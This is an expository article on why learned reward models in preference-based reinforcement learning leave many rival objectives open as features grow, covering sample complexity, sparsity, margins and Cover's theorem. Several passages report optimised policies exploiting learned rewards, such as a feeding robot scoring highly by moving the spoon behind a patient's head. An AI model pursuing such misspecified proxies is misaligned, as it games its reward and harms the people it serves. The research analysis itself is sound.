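# The curse of dimensionality in learned reward models and the rival objectives it leaves open

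## Reward models, features and the meaning of dimension

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a behaviour or response. Engineers train it on human judgements, then train an AI system to act in ways that raise the score. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write a scoring formula in advance, such as answering a question helpfully or feeding a patient with a robot arm. A known weakness is that a limited number of judgements must determine how the score depends on every property of the behaviour that the model can measure. As the number of properties grows, the judgements cover less of the range of possible behaviour, and more scoring functions fit all the judgements but give high scores to different behaviour. Problems of this kind are called the "curse of dimensionality".

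### From comparisons to a policy

The training data consist of comparisons, each containing two behaviours, or two responses to the same prompt, and a label recording which one a person preferred. In robotics, a behaviour is usually a trajectory, the sequence of states a robot passes through and the actions it takes. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that people often find comparisons easier to give than demonstrations or raw scores.

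To get from labels to scores, engineers need an assumption about how people choose. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two behaviours, then

P(B preferred to A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

For a trajectory, r is the sum of the scores at each time step. The probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring option depends only on the gap between the two options' scores: a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore allows for human error, which it makes more likely when the scores are close.

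Training searches for the scoring function that makes the observed labels most probable. The quantity it maximises is the likelihood, a product with one factor for each comparison:

L(r) = product of exp r(preferred) / (exp r(preferred) + exp r(rejected)).

Suppose four people watch the same two arm movements, and three of them prefer B. If the model scores A and B equally, the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.063. The likelihood is highest, at 0.105, when B scores 1.1 more than A, which gives each vote for B a probability of 0.75 and the single vote for A a probability of 0.25. At a gap of 2 it falls to 0.081, because the model now assigns the vote for A a very low probability. Scores of 0 and 1.1 give the same likelihood as scores of 100 and 101.1, so the data do not determine the absolute level of the scores. If all four people had chosen B, the likelihood would have kept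 rising as the gap widened, which is one reason engineers penalise or cap the size of a model's weights.

Once the reward model is finished, engineers optimise a policy against it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a chatbot's policy is the language model itself. A reinforcement learning algorithm repeatedly runs the policy, scores the results with the reward model and adjusts the policy towards whatever scored higher. Tien and colleagues ran this loop for a million time steps in their robot simulations. For language models, *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) describes fine-tuning on good example answers, then fitting the reward model, then reinforcement learning against it.

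In this basic arrangement, no human looks at what the policy does during the loop. The reward model is trained on comparisons of one set of behaviours, but the policy gradually produces different ones. Distribution shift is this difference between the reward model's training inputs and the inputs it receives during policy optimisation. Optimisation drives the shift because it moves the policy towards high scores wherever they lie, including in regions that no comparison covered.

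A simulated feeding robot shows how this goes wrong. In Tien and colleagues' data, nearly every trajectory brought the spoon to the patient's mouth from the front. As long as the spoon stays in front, the signed difference between spoon and mouth along one axis is as informative as the distance between them, and the trained reward model relied on the signed difference. It ranked 97.6% of unseen test comparisons correctly, but it gave even higher scores to a spoon that continued past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

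The same researchers measured distribution shift by training a classifier to separate the states and actions in the reward model's training data from those of the optimised policy. The more easily the classifier separates them, the larger the estimated shift. The researchers also tried penalising the policy for drifting away from the training data, but performance got worse because the penalty term gave the policy another quantity to exploit. They expect that other versions of the idea could succeed.

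### What d counts

A feature is any measurable property of the input that the reward model can use, and d is the number of features. In Reacher, a standard simulated task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The reward model receives 13 numbers: the cosine and sine of each joint angle, the angular velocity of each joint, the two coordinates of the target, three numbers for the offset between fingertip and target, and the torque at each joint. The true reward uses only the offset and the torques, and is higher when both are small.

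Engineers usually build a language reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with a single output, the score. The features are the numbers in the layer just below. Yao and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model in which that layer has 2,048 numbers. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, with one weight per feature. The numbers have no names, and a property that a person would recognize in a chatbot's answer, such as length or tone, may be spread across many of them.

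The table shows how many features affect the true reward and how many do not in four simulated tasks, based on Tien and colleagues' feature lists. It also includes the language model for comparison.

| Input to the reward model | d | Affect the true reward | Do not affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Reacher | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Feeding | 40 | 19 | 21 |
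| Itch Scratching | 42 | 19 | 23 |
| Last hidden layer of Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | unknown | unknown |

The number of features differs from the number of adjustable parameters. The Reacher reward model takes 13 inputs but has roughly 10,000 weights, because it passes those inputs through two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. In a language model, the 2,048 features stay fixed if engineers train only the new output layer. Fine-tuning the whole network leaves d at 2,048 but changes what each feature measures. Yao and colleagues assume fixed features in their theory and ran experiments both ways.

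The likelihood depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. When the score is a weighted sum of features, a comparison therefore gives no information about the weight of a feature that has the same value for both answers. This includes any feature that depends only on the prompt, if both answers respond to the same prompt.

### Causal, irrelevant and spurious features

A feature is causal if changing it while holding every other input fixed can change the true reward. A feature is irrelevant if the true reward does not depend on it. Tien and colleagues call irrelevant features distractors. A spurious feature is an irrelevant feature that correlates with the preference labels in the training data. In Reacher, the angular velocities are irrelevant, but they were also spurious because states with high velocity happened to have slightly higher reward in the training data. They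 might not have been spurious if the data had been collected differently.

Whether a feature is causal also depends on which other features are in the list. The joint angles and the target's coordinates together determine the fingertip's offset from the target, so they carry a good deal of information about the reward. They count as irrelevant only because the offset is already an input, and the angles would become causal if it were removed. Sorting features this way can be awkward even for people who know the true reward. In the feeding task, the feature list marks the spoon's position as a distractor, but the outline of the true reward includes it as an input.

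Answer length is a harder case. If someone asks a chatbot how vaccines work and raters mostly prefer the longer of two explanations, the reason may be that longer explanations cover more of the steps. This can be tested by lengthening a good explanation without adding content, for instance by restating its conclusion. If the longer version is no more useful to the person who asked, length was spurious and only correlated with coverage. But if someone requests a summary of under 100 words, a 300-word answer fails the request however accurate it is, so length is causal. Tien and colleagues note that a variable may be causal in one context and not in another. A feature can therefore be called causal only over a given range of prompts, and a reward model with one fixed weight for length will be wrong on some prompts.

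The padding test has its own flaw, since padding takes up the reader's time. For many readers, extra words without content make an answer slightly worse, so length does have a causal effect, but with the opposite sign to the correlation in the data. Raters may also favour long answers because they look thorough. The labels then depend directly on length, although what the person wants does not. In Tien and colleagues' causal diagram, human bias and noise are a separate, unobserved influence on the label and do not affect the true reward. Length is still spurious by the definition above, but no analysis of the labels alone could establish that, because someone has to decide what the true reward is meant to be.

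### Bellman's phrase and the two problems behind it

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined "the curse of dimensionality" in his work on dynamic programming, a method for problems with many successive decisions. The method computes the best total reward obtainable from each state a system can be in. Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, traces the phrase to the preface of a 1956 technical report. Bellman wrote there that solutions are far from routine when there are many variables, and added, "All this may be subsumed under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'."

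Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) give the arithmetic in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*. If each of N variables can take M values, a table with one entry per state needs M^N entries. With M = 100, three variables need a million entries, which was more than the computers of the time could handle. Bellman and Dreyfus instead stored the coefficients of an approximating polynomial. For five variables, 252 coefficients replaced 10 billion grid points. This works only if the function is smooth enough for such a polynomial to approximate it well. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that no algorithm avoids the exponential growth for continuous decision problems in general. It may be avoidable for narrower classes of problem with helpful structure.

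Bellman was limited by memory and computing time, whereas reward learning is limited by the amount of human judgement available, so its data are thin. Dividing each of Reacher's 13 features into ten intervals gives 10 trillion cells, compared with 100,000 for the five causal features alone. The largest training set that Tien and colleagues used held 52,326 comparisons, made by pairing up 324 trajectories. These figures exaggerate the difficulty somewhat, because a reward model does not learn each cell separately, and many cells are impossible to reach since the cosine and sine of an angle cannot vary independently. If the reward is a weighted sum, the number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. Still, eight of the 13 features have no bearing on the true reward, and the data have to cover them too.

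The other problem is that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons but lead to different behaviour when a policy optimises them. These rival rewards can exist even where data are plentiful. If two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every behaviour anyone has compared, the reward w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ reduces to (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and the comparisons can determine only the sum of the weights. The weight pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) then give identical scores on every training item, but different scores once a policy finds a way to raise one feature without the other. More comparisons in which the features are equal would not help to choose between these pairs.

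Rawat and Rust also treat the two as separate challenges, which they call the curse of dimensionality and the identification problem. Their data are a person's observed actions rather than comparisons, and the curse they describe concerns computation. They explain the identification problem by counting. With ten states and three actions, a complete description of someone's behaviour contains 20 free numbers, two probabilities for each state, while the reward function has 30. Even perfect knowledge of the behaviour therefore leaves the reward undetermined unless the observer adds assumptions.

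Data can also be sparse without leaving rival objectives open. Suppose engineers know that the true reward depends on one particular feature out of 2,048, and that it either always rises or always falls as that feature increases, but they don't know which. Their comparisons will cover almost none of the 2,048-dimensional space, yet a few reliable labels are enough to show whether the reward rises or falls.

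An additional irrelevant feature tends to cause both thin data and rival rewards, because it adds an axis for the data to cover and a weight that the comparisons may not determine. Engineers can relieve thin data by collecting more comparisons of the same kind, but to remove rival rewards they need comparisons in which the entangled features vary separately, or a restriction on which features the reward may use.

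## How many comparisons are needed as features are added

The number of comparisons engineers need depends on what they can assume about the true reward. If they assume only that it varies smoothly with the features, the number grows exponentially with d. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the number grows in proportion to d. If most of the weights are also zero, it grows much more slowly.

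### How quickly data thin out

When each feature is divided into ten intervals, as in the earlier Reacher example, a million data points average one per cell with six features and one per 10,000 cells with ten features.

A learning algorithm can fill in an empty cell from the nearest data, assuming that similar behaviour deserves similar scores. But when there are many features, the nearest data are far away. Suppose the data evenly fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the reward at a point is estimated from the 1% of the data around it. With d features, a smaller cube that holds 1% of the data has sides of length 0.01^(1/d), which is 0.10 for two features, 0.63 for ten and 0.955 for 100. With 100 features, the nearest 1% of the data therefore span about 95% of the range of every feature, so their average reward is a poor estimate of the reward at that point.

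### Rewards known only to be smooth

Statisticians describe smoothness with a number, a. When a = 1, the reward cannot change faster than some fixed slope. Higher values also limit how fast the slope itself can change. If engineers know nothing else about the reward, the best average squared error they can guarantee from n data points is of order

n^(−2a/(2a+d)).

The exponent comes from a trade-off, which is easiest to see when a = 1. Suppose the algorithm averages the data within cells of side h. The true reward varies by roughly h within a cell, which contributes a squared error of about h². Each cell holds about n × h^d data points, so noise contributes about 1/(n × h^d). Smaller cells reduce the first error but increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are about equal, at h = n^(−1/(2+d)), and the squared error is then about n^(−2/(2+d)).

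At this rate, reaching an error of 0.1 with d features takes 10^((2+d)/2) comparisons, ignoring constants, so every two extra features multiply the number by ten. That is about 100 comparisons with two features, a million with ten and 100 billion with 20.

Even these figures may be optimistic, because the rate applies to noisy measurements of the reward itself, and a comparison reveals less. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on the squared error of deep networks trained on comparisons, which falls as n^(−a/(2a+d)). This exponent is half the earlier one, which squares the numbers, to 10^4, 10^12 and 10^22. Networks can do better than this limit when the reward has more structure. In simulations with ten features and only 16,384 training comparisons, Luo and colleagues found that a wide range of network sizes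 came close to the best performance they observed. The true reward there depended on a single weighted sum of transformed features, which is a much stronger property than smoothness.

### When the data have fewer dimensions than features

A common reply is that real data seldom fill all the dimensions available to them. For example, eight freely varying quantities determine Reacher's 13 inputs: two joint angles, two angular velocities, two target coordinates and two torques. The inputs therefore lie on an eight-dimensional surface, so their intrinsic dimension is eight. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) shows that deep networks can learn at the rate n^(−2a/(2a+d)) with d as the intrinsic dimension. For Reacher, with a = 1 and an error of 0.1, this reduces the number of data points needed from about 30 million to 100,000.

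Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extended the idea to comparisons. They assume that all inputs lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface that does not bend too sharply, and that the reward depends on a few underlying features that are smooth functions of the input. Under these assumptions, the exponent in their guarantee for the reward depends on the number of underlying features, not the number of inputs. To support the second assumption, they point to earlier systems that learned preferences from small datasets. This evidence is indirect, since easy comparisons could also explain why small datasets were enough.

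Intrinsic dimension helps more with redundant features than with irrelevant ones. Adding a copy of an existing feature leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged, although it allows more rewards to fit the data. Adding an irrelevant feature that varies independently of the others raises the intrinsic dimension by one, and then only an assumption about the reward can keep down the number of comparisons needed.

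The guarantee also applies to average error on inputs like those in the comparisons. When Li and colleagues use the learned reward to evaluate a policy, they multiply the reward's error by a factor that measures how much the policy's behaviour differs from the behaviour people compared, and this factor can grow without limit. The feeding robot's training data had a low intrinsic dimension partly because the spoon nearly always stayed in front of the patient, but the optimised policy did not keep it there.

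### Weighted sums and sparsity

A reward that is a weighted sum of d features has only d unknown weights, so it takes far fewer comparisons to learn. Yao and colleagues measure the squared error in the estimated gap between two options' scores, averaged over the training comparisons. Without further assumptions, the minimax rate for this error is d/n, where n is the number of comparisons, meaning that some method achieves this rate whatever the true weights are and no method can guarantee a better one. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed to reach the same error.

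Under sparsity, only k of the d weights differ from zero, and Yao and colleagues prove that the minimax rate improves to

k log(d/k) / n.

The factor k reflects the weights to be estimated, and the logarithm reflects the difficulty of finding out which features they belong to.

The last hidden layer of Llama-3.2-1B has d = 2,048 features. If k = 92 of them (about 4.5%) are relevant, k log(d/k) is about 285, roughly a seventh of the 2,048 without sparsity. Adding 2,048 irrelevant features doubles the figure without sparsity to 4,096 but raises the sparse figure only to about 349.

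These figures omit constants, so they are useful as ratios, not as counts. Just specifying which 92 of the 2,048 features matter takes about 537 bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so 285 comparisons could not identify them all.

Two methods use sparsity. The l0 method allows at most k nonzero weights. It fits a model to every set of k features and keeps the best. This achieves the minimax rate, but nobody can run it at scale, because the number of ways to choose 92 features from 2,048 has 162 digits.

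The l1 method adds a penalty of β(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|) to the average negative log-likelihood that training minimises. A weight then moves away from zero only if this improves the fit by more than β per unit of weight. With n comparisons, an irrelevant feature usually has a chance correlation with the labels of about 1/√n, and the largest of d such correlations is around √(log d / n). A penalty slightly above that level keeps most irrelevant features at zero. Because the level rises so slowly with d, adding irrelevant features requires few extra comparisons. The l2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, shrinks them but rarely makes them exactly zero, because its effect fades as a weight gets smaller.

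Yao and colleagues prove two rates for the l1 method. The slow rate, √(k log d / n), holds however the features are correlated, but halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. At the fast rate, k log d / n, halving the error takes only twice as many. In the example above, k log d is about 700, so the l1 method, which engineers can run in practice, reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about three, compared with seven for the ideal method.

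### When the fast rate fails

The fast rate depends on the restricted eigenvalue condition, which requires any error in the weights that is concentrated on a few features to show up in the predicted score gaps for the training comparisons. An error is concentrated if, for some set of at most k features, the absolute errors on all other features add up to no more than three times those within the set. The squared change that such an error causes in the score gaps, averaged over the comparisons, must be at least half the sum of the squared errors in the weights.

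Strong correlation between features can break the condition. Suppose two features are on the same scale and their differences have a correlation of ρ across the comparisons. An error of +1 in one weight and −1 in the other has a sum of squares of 2, but the average squared change in the score gap is only 2 − 2ρ. The condition fails once ρ exceeds 0.5. The threshold of one half is partly a convention, and a lower one would give the same rate with a worse constant. But at ρ = 1 no threshold above zero works, because the two features cannot be separated using the comparisons. The penalty does not separate them either, since it is the same for the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5).

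A stronger condition, called incoherence, is easier to interpret. It requires the correlation between any two features to be at most 1/(32k), which is 0.00034 when k = 92. Even unrelated features would have chance correlations of about 0.0036 in a dataset of 76,300 comparisons, the size of one that Yao and colleagues used. Incoherence is sufficient for the fast rate but not necessary, so the rate may still hold without it. But engineers cannot take the rate for granted with a language model's features, many of which tend to vary together.

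The measure of error also covers only directions in which the training comparisons vary, so a small error does not rule out rival rewards like those in the earlier example of two features that are always equal. Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the weights themselves when the restricted eigenvalue condition holds. That bound carries over to new behaviour if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The condition is most likely to fail when features are entangled, which is when engineers most need the bound.

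### Algorithms that cannot exploit sparsity

Many standard methods do not include an l1 penalty. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) examines how this affects the number of examples needed for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum. Fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on the differences between two options' features, so the results are directly relevant to reward models. With an l1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

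Ng also proved that for any rotation-invariant algorithm, there is a problem where a single feature determines every label but the algorithm still needs a number of examples at least proportional to d. An algorithm is rotation-invariant if rotating all the inputs, both training and test, leaves its predictions unchanged. A rotation replaces each feature with a blend of many, so a reward that depended on one feature may then depend on all of them. A rotation-invariant algorithm performs equally well in both cases, so it cannot favour rewards that use few features. Such algorithms include logistic regression with an l2 penalty or no penalty, support vector machines with most kernels, and neural networks trained by ordinary gradient descent from a symmetric random start.

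In his simulations, he used 100 training examples with one relevant feature and increased the total number of features to 1,000. The l1 version's error rate stayed very low throughout, while the l2 version's quickly approached 50%, no better than guessing. The l1 version also did better both when three features were relevant and when relevance declined exponentially from one feature to the next.

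The bound describes a worst case with little data, but noise in the labels can make the problem persist with more data. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier lower bounds of this kind become empty once there are as many examples as features, because without noise, ordinary linear regression then finds the one relevant feature exactly. The paper proves that when the label is one feature plus random noise of equal variance, any rotation-invariant algorithm still has an expected squared error of about 0.1 with nine times as many examples as features, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

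Human choices are themselves a source of label noise. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares soft labels, which give the exact probability that the answer is yes, such as 75%, with hard labels, which are a single yes or no drawn with that probability, like one person's vote in a comparison. With soft labels and more examples than features, a rotation-invariant algorithm can recover the true weights exactly. With hard labels, its expected loss exceeds the best possible by at least order (d − 1)/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of examples. A simple alternative achieves order s log d / n, where s is the number of causal features. With 2,048 features, five of them causal, the numerators are 2,047 and about 38. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed features, which is more favourable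 than real data.

Ghosh and colleagues use an alternative that needs no penalty. They write each weight as a product of two numbers, u × v, train both by gradient descent, and stop early. The gradient for u is proportional to v and vice versa, so large weights grow faster than small ones. The weights on causal features therefore become large before the weights on irrelevant features have fitted much noise. Warmuth and colleagues found that on their linear problems Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks, instead fitted the noise before the signal.

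This assumes that the reward is sparse in the features as given. A reward model with a frozen language model and an unpenalised output layer is rotation-invariant, so Ng's bound applies to it. But if helpfulness depends on a combination of all 2,048 hidden values, then k is 2,048 and an l1 penalty offers no advantage. Only experiments can show whether the reward is closer to sparse or to such a combination.

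### Testing the l1 penalty

Yao and colleagues first tested the l1 penalty on synthetic data with 100 features, where they knew the true weights. They chose k features at random, gave them random weights, and drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Over 20 repetitions, the penalized method had lower error than ordinary maximum likelihood. Its advantage grew as k fell and was largest with few comparisons, as the theory predicts.

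They then trained reward models on human comparisons of chatbot responses. When they fine-tuned the whole network, a penalty on the last layer raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 0.9% for both Llama-3.2-1B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. This figure is the peak of a curve fitted to results at many penalty strengths, so it slightly overstates the gain. When they froze the Llama network and trained only the output layer, the penalty, set to 0.5/√n without tuning, raised accuracy by at least 3%.

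The difference between the two gains makes sense, because full fine-tuning can change the features so that the output layer has less to discard. With a frozen network, the output layer must use features learned for predicting text.

The penalised output layers kept between 4.2% and 7.5% of their weights. This share depends on the penalty, so it is not a reliable estimate of how many features people's preferences depend on. On one dataset it rose from 4.5% with 800 comparisons to 7.5% with 3,200, while the formula halved the penalty. The earlier figure of k = 92 comes from the training set of 800 comparisons. With k = 154, from the set of 3,200, the ideal saving falls from sevenfold to fivefold.

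The accuracy gains show that most of the weights were not needed to predict choices in similar data. Yao and colleagues did not optimise a policy against the sparse reward models, so the experiments do not show whether the remaining weights were on causal features or on spurious ones that predicted the labels well.

### Reusing the same behaviours

In the formulas so far, every comparison counts as new evidence, but engineers often build many comparisons from a small set of behaviours. The largest robot training set mentioned earlier, for example, contains every possible pair of its 324 trajectories. If the labels follow one consistent ranking, they contain no more information than the ranking itself, which takes about 2,240 bits to write down.

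*On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) derives a guarantee that allows for this overlap. For a linear score with normally distributed features, an error of ε in the weights is guaranteed with a number of distinct behaviours, N, of order d/ε², and a number of comparisons of order d N log³N / ε². If N is as small as the guarantee allows, it is proportional to d, so the number of comparisons grows at least as fast as d². These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and fewer can be enough in practice. The paper cites a medical study in which a network with 5.9 million parameters, trained on comparisons among just 80 images, still performed well on test images.

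Their full bound also divides by the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least. If two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, and the bound requires 100 times as many comparisons as it would if they were uncorrelated. Adding a near-duplicate of an existing feature can raise the bound more than adding an independent one.

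### Margin and connectivity

Two datasets with the same features and the same number of comparisons can produce reward models of very different quality. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trace the difference to two quantities. One is the margin, which is the gap between the true scores of two responses. The reward model ranks a pair correctly as long as its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so a wider margin leaves more room for error.

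Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons reveal disagreements between reward functions that would appear on the test distribution. Each pair of reward functions the model could learn has a ratio of disagreement on the training comparisons to disagreement on the test distribution, and connectivity is the smallest of these ratios. If it is close to zero, two reward functions can look nearly identical in training and still rank new responses differently. For linear rewards, connectivity reduces to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, much like the quantity in the bound for reused behaviours.

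Pukdee and colleagues combine the two in a lower bound on accuracy. For any threshold m,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least m) − C / (m² × connectivity),

where C depends on the complexity of the model class and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If connectivity halves, keeping the same bound takes four times as many comparisons. If all the margins halve, it takes 16 times as many.

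The test used four reward models, each a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a linear output layer trained on 10,000 comparisons from a different public preference dataset. All four were evaluated on the same UltraFeedback comparisons, which cover general instruction-following.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
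| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy ranges over eight percentage points here even though d and n are fixed. SHP gave higher accuracy than the two datasets that emphasise safety despite its smaller margins, which fits its much higher connectivity. The evidence is limited, because PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with both a smaller margin and lower connectivity, and the dataset with the highest accuracy had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test data. In the simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

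Luo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about margins. They bound how much true reward an algorithm loses if it always picks the option with the highest learned score. With no assumption about how clear people's preferences are, a squared error of 0.001 in the reward model gives a bound of about 0.1, ignoring constants. As preferences become clear-cut, the bound approaches 0.001. When they made a larger share of the training labels close to coin flips, the losses rose and varied more from run to run.

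A wide margin makes it easy to get the order of two options right but reveals little about how much better the winner is, which matters for a policy that must trade one feature against another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the size of the gap is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the likelier answer. That is 0.25 for two equally good options and 0.045 when the gap is 3. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) bases its guarantee on the opposite assumption, that engineers seldom compare options with very different rewards. This is compatible with the case for wide margins, which concerns learning the order of the options rather than the sizes of the gaps.

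Margin and connectivity can also trade off against each other. In best-of-N sampling, a common way to build preference data, a model generates N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the pipeline pairs it with one of the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the margins in the learned reward grow roughly in proportion to N, while connectivity tends to fall. With N = 2, both responses come from the worse half of the model's output a quarter of the time. With N = 16, the best response comes from that half once in 65,536 prompts, so the data contain almost no comparisons between two mediocre responses.

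Which effect dominates depends on how much data there is. In synthetic tests, a larger N did better with few comparisons, but N = 2 matched or beat it with 8,192 or more. With real prompts, 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 at N = 2. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce. However, finding the best of 16 responses by comparing two at a time takes 15 judgements. Their estimate of about log₂N would give four, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament of 16, not the number of matches. If people judge in pairs, the 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 take 30,720 judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 at N = 2. The larger N saves work only if a person can pick the best of 16 almost at a glance, as may be possible with images.

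## Why many different rewards fit the same comparisons

Training produces one reward model, but the comparisons seldom determine which one. The compatible set contains every reward function in the model class that fits the training comparisons as well as any other in the class. *UBP2* (2026), which develops a method for learning rewards from preferences, calls such a set an equivalence class and treats the learned reward as a proxy drawn from it, not as the true reward.

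In the strict sense, two rewards fit a set of comparisons equally well if they give the labels the same likelihood. In a looser sense, a reward fits if it ranks every comparison correctly. Scores of 0 and 1 for two behaviours give the same ranking as scores of 0 and 2, but the Bradley-Terry model assigns the label a different probability in each case. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) uses the looser sense and measures ambiguity by the size of the set of rewards that fit, which is a count if the set is finite and a volume if the weights vary continuously.

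The main example is a self-driving car that learns from a human driver. In the data, the driver always stops for a person crossing the road with dogs, and no dog appears without a person. Four rewards fit this data, including R3, the one people intended.

| Situation | R1: pedestrians | R2: pedestrians with dogs | R3: pedestrians or dogs | R4: any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking dogs (in the data) | stop | stop | stop | stop |
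| Person alone | stop | drive on | stop | stop |
| Dog alone | drive on | drive on | stop | stop |
| Plastic bag | drive on | drive on | drive on | stop |

A real driving record would include people without dogs, and a single stop for one of them would rule out R2. Dogs alone on the road are much rarer, so R1 and R3 could both still fit a very long record. Mahmud and colleagues point out that more data from the same source may add nothing new, and that some situations are too dangerous to demonstrate.

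Extra features enlarge the compatible set in three ways, which differ in how much data it takes to undo them.

### Single features that match by chance

Suppose a feature has two possible values, such as whether an answer has an even or odd number of words, and the two answers in each comparison always differ on it. If the feature has nothing to do with people's choices, they will prefer the even answer half the time on average. The chance that they prefer it in all n comparisons is 2^(−n), or one in 1,024 for ten comparisons. With 1,024 such features, about one will match all ten choices, and a reward that uses only that feature will rank the whole training set correctly.

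More data removes these matches quickly. With 1,024 features, 17 comparisons bring the expected number of matches below 0.01, and with a million features, 27 do. Doubling the number of features adds one comparison, so the number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically, as it does for sparse methods.

Noise makes the task harder but doesn't change this pattern. If labellers choose wrongly a quarter of the time, even the causal feature matches only about 75% of the labels, and some irrelevant feature may match at least as many. With 1,024 features, about 170 comparisons keep the risk of this below 1%, and each doubling of the number of features requires ten more comparisons.

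These numbers include only comparisons in which the feature differs between the two options. A feature that differs in three comparisons out of 1,000 has a one in eight chance of agreeing with all three labels, so a large dataset can still provide very little evidence about a rare feature.

### Combinations of features

Irrelevant features can also fit the labels together even when none of them fits the labels alone. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Each comparison is a point in d-dimensional space whose coordinates are the differences between the two options' features. Some choice of weights fits the labels if a flat surface through the origin separates the points where people preferred the first option from those where they preferred the second.

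The electrical engineer Thomas Cover counted how many sets of labels such a surface can produce. The result usually carries the date of his 1965 paper, but Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already proved it in a report for the US Air Force, and credited earlier proofs. The count requires general position, meaning that any d or fewer of the points are linearly independent. Out of the 2^n possible sets of labels for n comparisons, the number that some linear reward fits is then

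L(n, d) = 2 × the sum of (n − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to d − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one comparison at a time. Take a set of labels that some linear reward fits. If one of the fitting rewards scores the two new options equally, a tiny change in its weights breaks the tie either way, so both labels are possible for the new comparison. If none does, only one label is possible. Requiring a tie removes one degree of freedom, so the number of sets that allow one is L(n, d − 1). Therefore

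L(n + 1, d) = L(n, d) + L(n, d − 1).

With two features, the count is 2 of the 2 possible sets of labels for one comparison, 4 of 4 for two, 6 of 8 for three and 8 of 16 for four.

As *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes, a linear reward with d features can fit every set of labels for n comparisons when n is no larger than d, and exactly half of them when n = 2d. The change is abrupt when there are many features. With 100 features, a linear reward can fit nearly all sets of labels for 150 comparisons, half for 200 and fewer than one in 1,000 for 250.

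Some weighted sum of 100 features will rank 100 comparisons perfectly even if none of the features is related to the labels. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence of a correct reward until the comparisons well outnumber the features. The 2,048 features in the Llama model discussed earlier can fit random labels on up to about 4,096 comparisons, if general position holds. Both of the smaller training sets, with 800 and 3,200 comparisons, fall below that limit, so an unpenalised output layer could have fitted random labels on either.

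The theorem also covers rewards that are nonlinear in their features but linear in their weights. A reward that uses 13 features together with all their squares and pairwise products has 104 weights, so it can fit half of all possible sets of labels on 208 comparisons, up from 26 with the 13 features alone.

New comparisons can stay ambiguous even after these chance fits become unlikely. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two surfaces that both fit the training data would label it differently. When the number of features d is large and the number of training comparisons n is above 2d, the share of ambiguous points is about 1/(n/d − 1). With 100 features, about half of new comparisons are ambiguous after 300 training comparisons, and about a tenth after 1,100. The formula treats all the sets of labels that a linear reward could fit as equally likely. Cover said it ignores that data often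 cluster by category and that training algorithms tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap, both of which would help in practice.

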